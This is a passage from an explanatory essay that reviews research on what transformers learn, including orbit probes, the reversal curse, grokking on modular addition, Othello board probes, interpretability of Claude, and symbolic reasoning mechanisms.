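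They then needed to find out what the model had learned about the systems behind those positions. Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, relies on the fact that a few examples never determine a rule completely, so every learner fills the gap with assumptions, called its inductive bias. A physicist given a few values of a new quantity would try to explain them with masses, positions and velocities. If the transformer has learned Newton's mechanics, it should tend to use those quantities too.

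The researchers first define a planet's state as everything that determines its motion according to the theory. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then invent 100 quantities that depend only on the state, such as a weighted sum of position and velocity, and fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on 100 examples of each. Each copy then predicts its quantity for the same set of new orbits.

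If the original transformer organised orbits by their Newtonian state, two orbits in nearly the same state would get nearly the same prediction from every copy. For two orbits $x_i$ and $x_j$, the researchers measure

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\big(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\right]$$

where $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on the small dataset $D$. The value is 0 if every copy gives both orbits the same prediction, and it falls as the predictions move apart. The researchers calculate the same thing for an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state directly, and compare the two. The transformer was a poor match. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

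In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself, using some true values, but it still predicted forces badly. They then took its predictions for five different samples of solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit each set. The program found a different formula each time. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance, and another made it proportional to $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$. The same program recovered Newton's law in all five cases when it was given the oracle's predictions.

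These formulas show that no single simple law describes the network's predictions. The network doesn't necessarily calculate cosines of cosines, because a program that has to fit a short formula to bad predictions will return something strange.

How the researchers encoded the data may explain part of the failure. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, token 3,500 is no more similar to token 3,501 than to token 12, so the transformer has to learn which positions are neighbours. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the published model and found that it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit appeared in its representation as four blurred clumps. A network without a reliable measure of position can hardly calculate a distance, let alone a force that depends on the square of that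 distance.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some random noise to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the transformer could use. With 100 positions, it encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost exactly, but the force less well. With only two, it encoded the force almost exactly and the ellipse less well. Newton's laws suggest why. For positions recorded at short intervals $\Delta t$,

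$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. A network that receives only $\vec r_t$ and $\vec r_{t-1}$ therefore has to compute the acceleration. One that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead, which gave better predictions in these experiments.

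The transformer with the long history had learned a real and compact rule, Kepler's, and nothing in its training favored Newton's. The original failure is therefore not evidence that transformers can only learn a patchwork. But the fix depended on already knowing Newton's laws. Liu and colleagues chose a history of two positions because they knew the form of those laws, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. They also measured what the network encodes, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured how it learns something new, and a network can encode a quantity without relying on it.

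### Facts that work in one direction

The orbit model had to find a rule, but in an older set of experiments the model only had to use facts from its training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented biographies for 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a model on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about some of the people, and tested it on questions about others. Because the people were fictional, the model could not have learned the answers from the web.

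The model could give almost anyone's birth date and 98% of their subjects. It was much worse at using these facts. After 10,000 practice questions, it could tell whether someone was born in an even-numbered month only 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also ranked 100 subjects and asked which of two people had studied the higher-ranked one. After practice on 50,000 people, the model was right 54% of the time. When it wrote down both subjects before comparing them, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

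Accuracy was lowest on reverse search. The biographies always named the person first, and when a question gave all the other details and asked for the name, the model was almost never right. Training on reverse questions about other people did not help, nor did using a larger model. Accuracy improved only when the details came before the name in the training text. GPT-4 had similar trouble with real text, giving the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the preceding sentence only 0.8% of the time. Because most people can't recite backwards either, Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on Chinese idioms and poems that many school-leavers can complete from either end, and it did poorly on those too.

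Other researchers called this the *reversal curse*, and it matters for Patel's question about medical discoveries. Suppose every text about a deficiency says it causes a certain headache, and every text about a drug says the drug causes the same headache. To notice the connection, a reader has to start from the headache and recall both causes. A model that can only go from cause to symptom has both facts but can't connect them unless a question mentions one of the causes.

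Both problems are smaller now. Models since o1 usually write out intermediate steps, which is what made comparison work in 2023. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. That gap is modest, but GPT-5's score isn't comparable with Allen-Zhu and Li's zero, because GPT-5 learned from web text, which often states a fact in both directions.

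In a multiple-choice format, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models in that study, and for nine they were easier. The paper concludes that the models know the association in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it. But a model could also answer these questions without a link from description to name, because when the right name is among the options, it can go from each name to its description and check which one fits.

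Two experiments from April 2026 support this more cautious reading. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide parts of a text and make the model restore them. These methods overcome the reversal curse, but only if the model has to predict the name itself during training. Even then, the measurements suggest that the model stores the forward and reverse versions of a fact as two separate entries, much like Claude's separate mechanisms for the colour of bananas. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to reason in writing before it answers. In successful cases, the model proposed a name, recalled that person's description and checked it against the question. This training improved the model's results, but it still did worse than when it was given the documents.

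A fact with two separate entries is shallow knowledge by the definition of depth used so far. A model can get around the problem by proposing names and checking them, but only if it proposes the right one. A model that can search a library of documents has a better option, because a search for the headache would return both texts.

### Good definitions and bad examples

A model can be inconsistent about a concept in more ways than about a single fact. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few well-chosen questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A teacher can't test a student on every possible haiku, but a student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will give a wrong definition and also write bad haikus. If a model can define a haiku perfectly and still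 get haikus wrong, passing the exam is much weaker evidence of understanding for the model than for the student. The paper calls this mismatch *Potemkin understanding*, after the villages with impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with this scheme, it chooses one that does not rhyme. It correctly answers that the word does not rhyme when asked to check.

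To find out how common this is, the researchers tested seven then-current models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

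The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that the model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Judging examples is a yes-or-no task, where guessing gives 50%, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task so that a rate of 1 matches guessing. The average potemkin rate was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. Without the doubling, the models were wrong about 27% of the time when judging examples, which is less often than on the other two tasks.

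The experiment's largest weakness is that it has no human control group. The argument requires that people who can define a concept can also use it, and Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of errors that they think no such person would make. But many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot it in a story. Some of the test items involved a similar task. They came from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists judged which bias each one showed. Without human scores on the same items, it is hard to tell whether the models' errors reflect a strange gap in understanding or ordinary difficulty.

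In another of their tests, which didn't involve comparison with humans, they had a model produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a fresh conversation which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. This is better evidence of incoherence in GPT-4o than the rhyme, and it suggests that later models were less incoherent.

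In a broader automated test, however, the reasoning models also did badly. Each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its own answers. The disagreement rate, doubled as before, was 0.66 for o3-mini and 0.50 for DeepSeek-R1. The paper treats every disagreement as a misunderstanding because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. This is a fair way to count errors, but it would count a calculation slip the same as a misunderstood concept.

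### Easy questions, sixteen times over

The Potemkin study tested only older models. The best recent evidence of the same kind comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. For example, models had to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or appearance but require the same skill.

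On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers then asked how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of its four questions and no mistakes in any of the 16. They estimated this from six tries per question. If $c_j$ of the six tries at question $j$ were correct, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

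which is the chance that four tries drawn at random from each question are all correct. The measure is strict. A model with 23 correct answers out of 24 gets only a third of the credit for that family, because four of the six tries at the failed question will include the bad one two times out of three. By this measure, the best five models averaged 86%, and the highest score was 92.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

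Much of the drop comes from requiring all 16 answers to be right. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 60% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the errors cluster on particular questions.

The pattern of failures is better evidence of how deeply the models understand. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, it usually failed on just one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. This looks like shallow knowledge, because a model that used one mechanism for the whole family should not depend so much on surface details. But different models tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on one variant, giving 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 on the other three questions combined. If each model had its own random gaps in knowledge,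 the failures should be more scattered. Some variants are probably just harder, although models trained on similar data could also share the same gaps.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and miscounting objects. More reasoning hardly helped with these. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its family score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. A model that miscounts mugs because two overlap may still understand counting.

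The clearest sign of surface patterns is the 8% of wrong answers in which the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle when the question had changed an important detail, or accepted a false assumption. In these cases the model evidently responded to the familiar wording rather than to the question asked. But the 8% covers all 18 models, and the best five got only about 2% to 4% of all answers wrong for any reason.

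People also made mistakes. Their individual answers to the original question in each family were correct 90.8% of the time. The researchers did not test people on the variants or on repeated tries, but if people's mistakes were independent, that rate would give four correct answers in a row only 68% of the time. The selection of questions also favours people, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly and at least three of four people had answered correctly. The test is therefore good for finding models' weaknesses, but it is weak evidence about how often models fail at everyday questions or whether people are more consistent.

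### Do the results carry over to the best models?

The most common reply to the taxi and orbit experiments is that the models were small and each was trained on only one subject. A frontier model's training data includes thousands of physics books, not just coordinates, and the model can also write out its reasoning, run code and check the result.

Vafa and colleagues tested three large models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although these models can recite Newton's law. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and they asked for hundreds of values in a single text answer. A physicist with only pen and paper might also do badly. The test was small,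 and a fairer one would let the models use code to plot the values against distance and fit a formula.

The other experiments give the reply some support. Varied training made the taxi and Othello models much more robust, and frontier models train on far more varied data than either. Written reasoning almost completely solved the 2023 comparison task, and in 2026 it raised one model's consistency on rule-following questions by more than 40 points. It helped less with reverse search and almost not at all with vision.

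The reply works best for rules that people have already written down. A frontier model can state Newton's law because its training text contains Newton's conclusions, so its success with orbits would not show that it could have found the law from the positions. The small orbit model is better evidence about subjects where nobody has stated the law yet. Biologists, for example, train models on protein and gene sequences in the hope of learning about the underlying mechanisms, but accurate predictions are weak evidence that the models have learned those mechanisms.

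A model that reasons in writing can instead find the law by proposing formulas and testing them against the data. The rule is then written down even if the weights never contained it, and other people can test it on new orbits without knowing how the model represents anything.

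## What evidence is there that abstract structure forms inside transformers?

Two networks can produce the same output in very different ways, as the two skull networks did. So to find out what a transformer has learned, researchers record its internal activity, or change that activity and see how the output changes.

### Reading activity and changing it

The most common way to find out what information a network holds is to train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts some fact from the network's activity. For a model that plays chess, the probe might predict whether a certain square holds a knight. If it is right about games it wasn't trained on, the activity must contain that information. Another method, the *logit lens*, sends the activity from a middle layer straight to the model's last step, which turns activity into a probability for every token. This roughly shows what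 the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

A model can contain information that it never uses. Its activity during a story about a wedding might reveal the season, because most weddings take place in the warmer months, even if no later layer uses that information. A powerful probe may also compute something that the model doesn't. If the activity contains a list of all the moves so far, the probe could learn to reconstruct the chessboard even though the model never did.

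Causal intervention directly tests whether a model uses the information inside it. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with three runs. Suppose a model completes "Barack's wife is born in" with "1964". In the first run, the researchers record the activity at every layer. In the second, they replace "Barack" with another name that leads to a different year, and record the activity again. In the third, they repeat the first run but overwrite the activity at one point in the network with its value from the second, then let the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer changes, the model was using information at that point. The researchers repeat this for many sentences, and the share of answers that change measures how strongly that point affects the answer.

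This is stronger evidence than a probe's success because only one thing differs between the first run and the third. But an intervention can show that one part of a network matters without ruling out that other parts do the same job, and forcing a value may put the network in a state that no real text would produce.

### Addition on a clock face

The clearest example of an abstract rule inside a transformer comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

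A 12-hour clock works in the same way, with 12 in place of 113. Each hour is 30° of a full turn, so 9 corresponds to 270° and 5 to 150°, which add up to 420°. Subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 60°, or 2 o'clock, the correct time five hours after 9. Someone could also memorise all 144 sums, but adding angles gives the right answer even for pairs they have never tried.

The network uses angles too. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which together fix a point on a circle, and it combines two angles with formulas from school trigonometry:

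$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 270° and 150°, the first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On the clock, 2 would score 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 would score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, would score −1.

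With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, and the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than the numbers next to it. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once. The step from each number to the next is a turn of about 45° on one circle and about 112°, 131°, 134° and 166° on the others. A wrong answer may be close to the right answer on one circle, but not on all five. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

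Nanda and colleagues found the circles by looking for regular waves in the network's weights and activity. Each circle corresponds to a wave of one frequency. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, whereas removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. This is deep knowledge in a very pure form, because one mechanism handles every pair. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry outside transformers, in a diffusion model that had learned modular addition from pictures. Diffusion models are the kind of network behind many image generators.

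Early in training, the transformer got every training problem right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen problems rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and without them, throughout training. They found three phases. The network first memorised the answers. It then gradually built up the circles, while its accuracy on unseen problems hardly improved. After it had learned the rule, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped.

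Weight decay favours solutions that need smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, where a *circuit* is a set of connected parts that does one job. The memorising circuit needs something extra for each new pair, while the circuit that uses angles needs the same amount however many pairs there are. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without pressure towards smaller weights. The transformers that Sheppard and colleagues trained on modular division did grok without weight decay, but took more than ten times as long as with it.

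### A board, or many local rules?

Most of what people know can't be reduced to one short rule, as modular addition can. The Othello model that Beckmann and Queloz discuss had a messier task. It received only lists of squares, such as "D3", with no picture of the board, yet it kept to legal moves even after an opening that researchers had excluded from its training data. Using probes, the researchers could determine from the model's activity whether almost any square was empty, black or white. When they changed that activity to represent a disc of the other colour, the model's next moves changed to ones that would be legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the model was using a representation of the board and not just the list of moves.

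Later researchers found that a simpler probe was enough if they trained it to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black, as the first probes had done. The simpler probe worked because the new labels matched how the model represented the board.

An accurate board does not show how the model works it out. In Othello, a new disc captures any unbroken line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour. A model could work out captures with one procedure, applied in every direction from every square. It could also use hundreds of local rules, each covering a few squares, such as "if the last move was D3 and the opponent held D4, D4 has probably changed colour". Together, such rules would give the right board in nearly every ordinary game. The studies that Kumar and colleagues cite found collections of such local rules.

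The model can therefore use a single representation of the board for every move, even if it computes that representation with many local rules. Local rules would also help explain why a model trained on championship games failed when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the moves, since its rules had only needed to work for positions that strong players reach. Their model trained on random games needed rules that worked for almost every position, however many rules it used.

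### Comparing facts and chaining them

Wang, Yue and colleagues tested whether a transformer can draw conclusions from facts stored in its weights without writing out the steps. They trained transformers from scratch on invented facts and some of the conclusions that follow from them. Some conclusions required *composition*, or chaining two facts. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. Others required *comparison*, such as deciding which of two people is older.

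The models learned all the basic facts, but the training data left out every conclusion drawn from some of them, 5% for composition and 10% for comparison. The in-distribution test used new conclusions from the remaining facts, which the models had already seen used in other conclusions. The out-of-distribution test used conclusions from the 5% or 10%, which the models had never seen combined with other facts.

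After about 14,000 steps on the composition task, the model got over 99% of its training examples right, but at most 9.2% of new in-distribution conclusions. After about 50 times as much training, it got almost all of the new conclusions right, but it still scored zero on the out-of-distribution test after 2 million steps. On the comparison task, a model of the same design also grokked, and it passed both tests.

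The researchers traced the difference to the way information passes through a transformer's layers once, from bottom to top. To find the birth year of Barack's wife, the lower layers first look up that she is Michelle. Only the upper layers can then look up Michelle's birth year, so they need their own copy of that fact. Training favors storing this copy only if the fact sometimes comes second in a chain. The facts set aside never did, so the upper layers did not contain them. To compare two ages, by contrast, the lower layers look up both at the same time and the upper layers only compare the results. Each fact is needed only in the lower layers, so the facts set aside worked as well as any others.

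The composition model had learned a general procedure but could not apply it to everything it knew. Its knowledge was fractured, in Kumar and colleagues' sense, because it had to store the same fact twice. Both the transformer's layout and the training data caused this. Writing out the steps avoids the problem because once the model has written "Michelle", the name enters again at the bottom layer, and the lower layers can look up the year.

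Another remedy is to use the same weights in every layer, so that each layer has access to the same facts. This improved out-of-distribution composition in Wang, Yue and colleagues' experiments. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such transformers in more detail in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* Their model learned to chain the facts that had been set aside. They then taught it 2,000 new facts. The model could often complete a chain right away if the new fact came first, but if the new fact came second, it identified the right person in the middle and couldn't complete the last step. Even with shared weights, it hadn't learned a rule for chaining any two facts.

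### Two steps and three languages in Claude

Large models are much harder to trace, partly because each neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. To get around this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The substitute replaces the neurons with 30 million *features*. Only a few are active at any moment, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers can then draw a graph of which features influence which others as the model produces an answer. Because the substitute is imperfect, they treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by altering activity inside Claude itself.

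In one example, Claude completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without writing out any steps. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised "Austin" as the answer would have no intermediate step to swap. The graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

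Claude's success fits the findings about small transformers. The capital of Texas appears in many contexts, some of which probably require it as a second reasoning step, so training would tend to store it in the upper layers. An obscure fact that appears in only one or two texts may not be stored there.

The researchers also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified parts of the graphs as multilingual, and 20 of the 27 features in those parts were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used. This is a strong result because an intervention found in one language worked in two others. However, the researchers had to force the synonym features to six times their normal activity, and the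 shared features had stronger connections to English words, so English remained something of a default.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. In a preliminary comparison of English paragraphs with their French translations, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025, *Circuits Updates*) found that features also overlapped more in the last sentences than in the first. The separation between languages that other researchers found in small models early in training is therefore not a fixed property of transformers.

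Addition in Claude is less tidy than in Nanda and colleagues' network. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the answer at about 92, and another works out that the last digit must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it instead described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

These are local rules, but Claude uses them widely. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Kumar and colleagues had worried that a model might do arithmetic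 one way for calculus and another way for physics, but at least in this case, Claude used the same feature for sums, astronomical data and citations.

Such examples show that shared structure can exist in a commercial model, but they don't show how common it is. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The separate mechanisms for the colour of bananas were found in the same company's models, so a single model can evidently have both shared and separate structure.

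### Rules that apply to any word

Texas and Austin are a familiar pair, so Claude could have learned a lot about them in particular. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on a task in which such associations are useless. Each problem gave two examples of a pattern and the beginning of a third, all made from random tokens. With words in place of the tokens, a problem might read "cup river cup, moon nine moon, leaf stone", and the answer would be "leaf". In other problems, the third item repeated the second instead of the first. The model got 95% of the problems right.

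The researchers found three stages, each involving *attention heads*, the parts of an attention layer that select which earlier positions to draw on. At the third word of an example, *symbol abstraction heads* locate an earlier copy of the same word and pass on its position, but not the word. The model can then represent both "cup" and "moon" in the same way, as a repeat of the first item. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the two finished examples to predict that another repeat of the first item comes next. Near the end, *retrieval heads* find the first word of the unfinished example, "leaf".

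To check this, the researchers compared "cup river cup" with "river cup cup". The final "cup" repeats the first item in one sequence and the second item in the other. They then moved the activity at the final "cup" from one context to the other. This pushed the model's prediction towards the answer required by the pattern the activity came from, which would not have happened if the heads they had identified carried only the word. The heads carried something very like a variable in algebra, a role that any word can fill.

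That task is simple, so the result may not extend to harder ones. The invented-language tests in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* use a much harder task, though they measure only behaviour. In one test, researchers gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw", and told them either to ignore the list and write an ordinary story or to write the story in a language built from those pairs. A system that just echoes its prompt should use the pairs about equally often in both cases. The listed pairs made up a median of 0.2% of letter pairs in GPT-4o's ordinary stories and 57% in its invented-language stories.

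The hardest test is a translation with about 17 rules whose correct answer shares no characters with the question. For example, the question uses the word "two" where the answer needs the digit. The researchers scored each answer's similarity to the correct one from 0 to 1. The Chinese model Qwen, with written reasoning switched on, had a median score of 0.65 and occasionally got the answer exactly right. GPT-4o had a median of 0.06. Llama3-70B did no better than random strings of the same characters, although a model of that name contains symbol abstraction heads.

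The models in these tests are old, and the newest ones might do much better. But the results show that having a mechanism for abstract roles doesn't guarantee that a model can follow many rules at once. All the models also did better when the answer looked more like ordinary text, so familiar patterns affected what they wrote even when they understood the instructions.

### An unnamed city

Wentworth's image of a model with a bag of map pieces suggests giving a model scattered facts about a place and testing whether it can work out where the place is. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) did this with GPT-3.5. The researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 statements about each city's distance or direction from other cities. One statement might put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney, which is true of a ring of places on the globe.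 The other cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not simply pick a near neighbour, and the researchers added error to the distances so they would not match figures the model had memorised.

The researchers asked the fine-tuned models which city a code name stood for (City 50337 was Paris), without letting them write out any reasoning. The models gave the right name 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred. Given a choice between typical foods from the right country and its neighbours, they assigned the correct food an average probability of 57%. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the training statements in the prompt instead of training on them, so the inference must have happened during training, through small changes to the weights.

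So a model can combine far more than the three or four pieces Wentworth had in mind, though not reliably. In a companion task, models inferring simple functions from examples did well on $x+14$ but did poorly on several functions that also involved multiplication. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both. Models could also work backwards from a function's output to its input, although their training covered only the forward direction. The researchers suggest that the reversal curse did not apply here because the models could already invert functions.

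A later experiment makes the city result less impressive. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated it with Google's Gemma 3 12B and examined what fine-tuning had changed. They got the same effect by learning a single pattern of numbers and adding it wherever the code name appeared. On their explanation, the model already has a representation of Tokyo, for example, that is connected to Japan and its food, and training only has to steer the code name towards it. The model would then be using the distances to identify a city it already knows. The explanation may be incomplete, because the pattern differed from one training run to the next and was usually unlike the difference between the model's representations of the code name and the real city.

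Wentworth doubted that a transformer could assemble a map, which is harder than finding a point on one. An experiment by Wang, Yue and colleagues comes closer to map assembly. They trained a transformer to compare people's ages, as before, but withheld some of the ages. For each person whose age was missing, it learned only how they compared with some of the people whose ages it knew. If Ann is older than Bob, who is 30, and younger than Carl, who is 32, then Ann must be 31. When the transformer had to compare two people whose ages were missing, it was right 99.3% of the time, and its activity showed that it had worked out most of the missing ages. GPT-4-Turbo, with the relevant facts in its prompt, scored 33.3%, the same as guessing between "older", "younger" and "the same age".

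GPT-4-Turbo is a poor stand-in for the reasoning models of 2026, but the small transformer's result does not depend on GPT-4-Turbo. The network built a single consistent ordering from scattered comparisons, and that ordering appeared nowhere in its training data. The conditions were very favourable, with one kind of fact, one kind of question and extremely long training. Every training example also rewarded building the ordering, whereas nobody had told the discoverers of continental drift to check whether two coastlines matched.

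### What decides between memorising and abstracting

To study when models form abstract rules, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained GPT-2-sized transformers on patterns like "cup river cup" and varied the training data. To measure whether a transformer represented the pattern abstractly, they replaced the average activity for one pattern with the average for the other, without changing the words. The *flip rate* is how often the model then gave exactly the answer that the other pattern required.

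| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Different words | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Different patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that always have the same role | all | about 0% | none | 98% |

In the last row, "river" might appear in training only as the item that does not repeat. A model can then learn each word's role instead of the pattern. Models that did this scored nearly 100% on ordinary test problems, so their accuracy did not reveal the shortcut. With a vocabulary of 100 words, these models failed when the researchers reversed the words' roles. With larger vocabularies, models passed the reversed test no matter how strongly the training data tied words to roles.

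Wang, Yue and colleagues had found something similar with facts. The number of conclusions per basic fact greatly affected whether their transformer generalised, while the total amount of data had no effect. With 18 conclusions for each fact, the model got 96.7% of unseen in-distribution conclusions right before it had finished fitting its training data. This is because a model that memorises everything has to store 19 items for each fact, the fact and its 18 conclusions, whereas one that has learned the rule needs at most two copies of the fact.

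Longer training can partly make up for less varied data. In Li and Webb's experiments, transformers with only 50 or 100 words first found a statistical shortcut that worked on new problems. Long afterwards, their flip rate rose sharply, even without weight decay. He and colleagues found that more varied data can also shorten training. When they added more chained examples for the facts they had set aside, their transformer learned composition in about 300,000 steps instead of a million, and used the same intermediate step as one that had grokked.

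They also trained a transformer on examples where those facts came only second in the chain. It showed the typical late jump in accuracy, but it reached its answers without the intermediate step. Later, it could memorise new facts but couldn't chain them. A sudden improvement on a test therefore doesn't prove that a model has found the general rule.

Architecture determined whether Wang, Yue and colleagues' transformers could chain the facts set aside, but it made little difference for Li and Webb's patterns. When Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed important for abstract roles, the flip rate stayed at 90% or more. Even a plain network with no attention reached 100%, though it took about twice as many steps to learn the task. Li and Webb's transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, as Llama did, but they lacked Llama's other two kinds of head and applied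 the pattern differently.

Surprisingly, with only 50 words, a two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the task, while a 12-layer one had a flip rate of 0%. Li and Webb think the smaller one had no room for the statistical shortcut. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that larger models share more between languages, but a commercial model has to fit far more varied text into its weights. Whether abstract structure forms may depend on how much room a model has relative to the variety of what it must learn.

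If varied examples lead a model to learn general mechanisms, the quality of its knowledge should differ from subject to subject. Arithmetic, grammar and the geography of the United States occur in so many forms that a general mechanism is the most efficient way to predict them. When a specialised topic has only a few dozen papers, all in similar words, a large model can easily memorise them, and training puts little pressure on it to learn anything more general. Kumar and colleagues predicted that knowledge of such topics would be fractured, and in these experiments the remedy was more varied examples.

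## Can neural networks recombine what they know in ways they were never shown?

Abstract structure inside a model helps with discovery only if the model can combine the parts in new ways. Researchers can test this when they know the training data or can show that no training data could contain most of the combinations they ask for.

### Too many combinations to memorise

There are more than 75 million ways to choose five skills from a list of 100:

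$$\binom{100}{5}=\frac{100\times 99\times 98\times 97\times 96}{5\times 4\times 3\times 2\times 1}=75{,}287{,}520$$

Adding a choice of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion combinations. If the skills and topics are fairly rare, even a vast collection of text will contain examples of only a small fraction of these. A model that can handle any combination must therefore be able to handle ones it has never seen.

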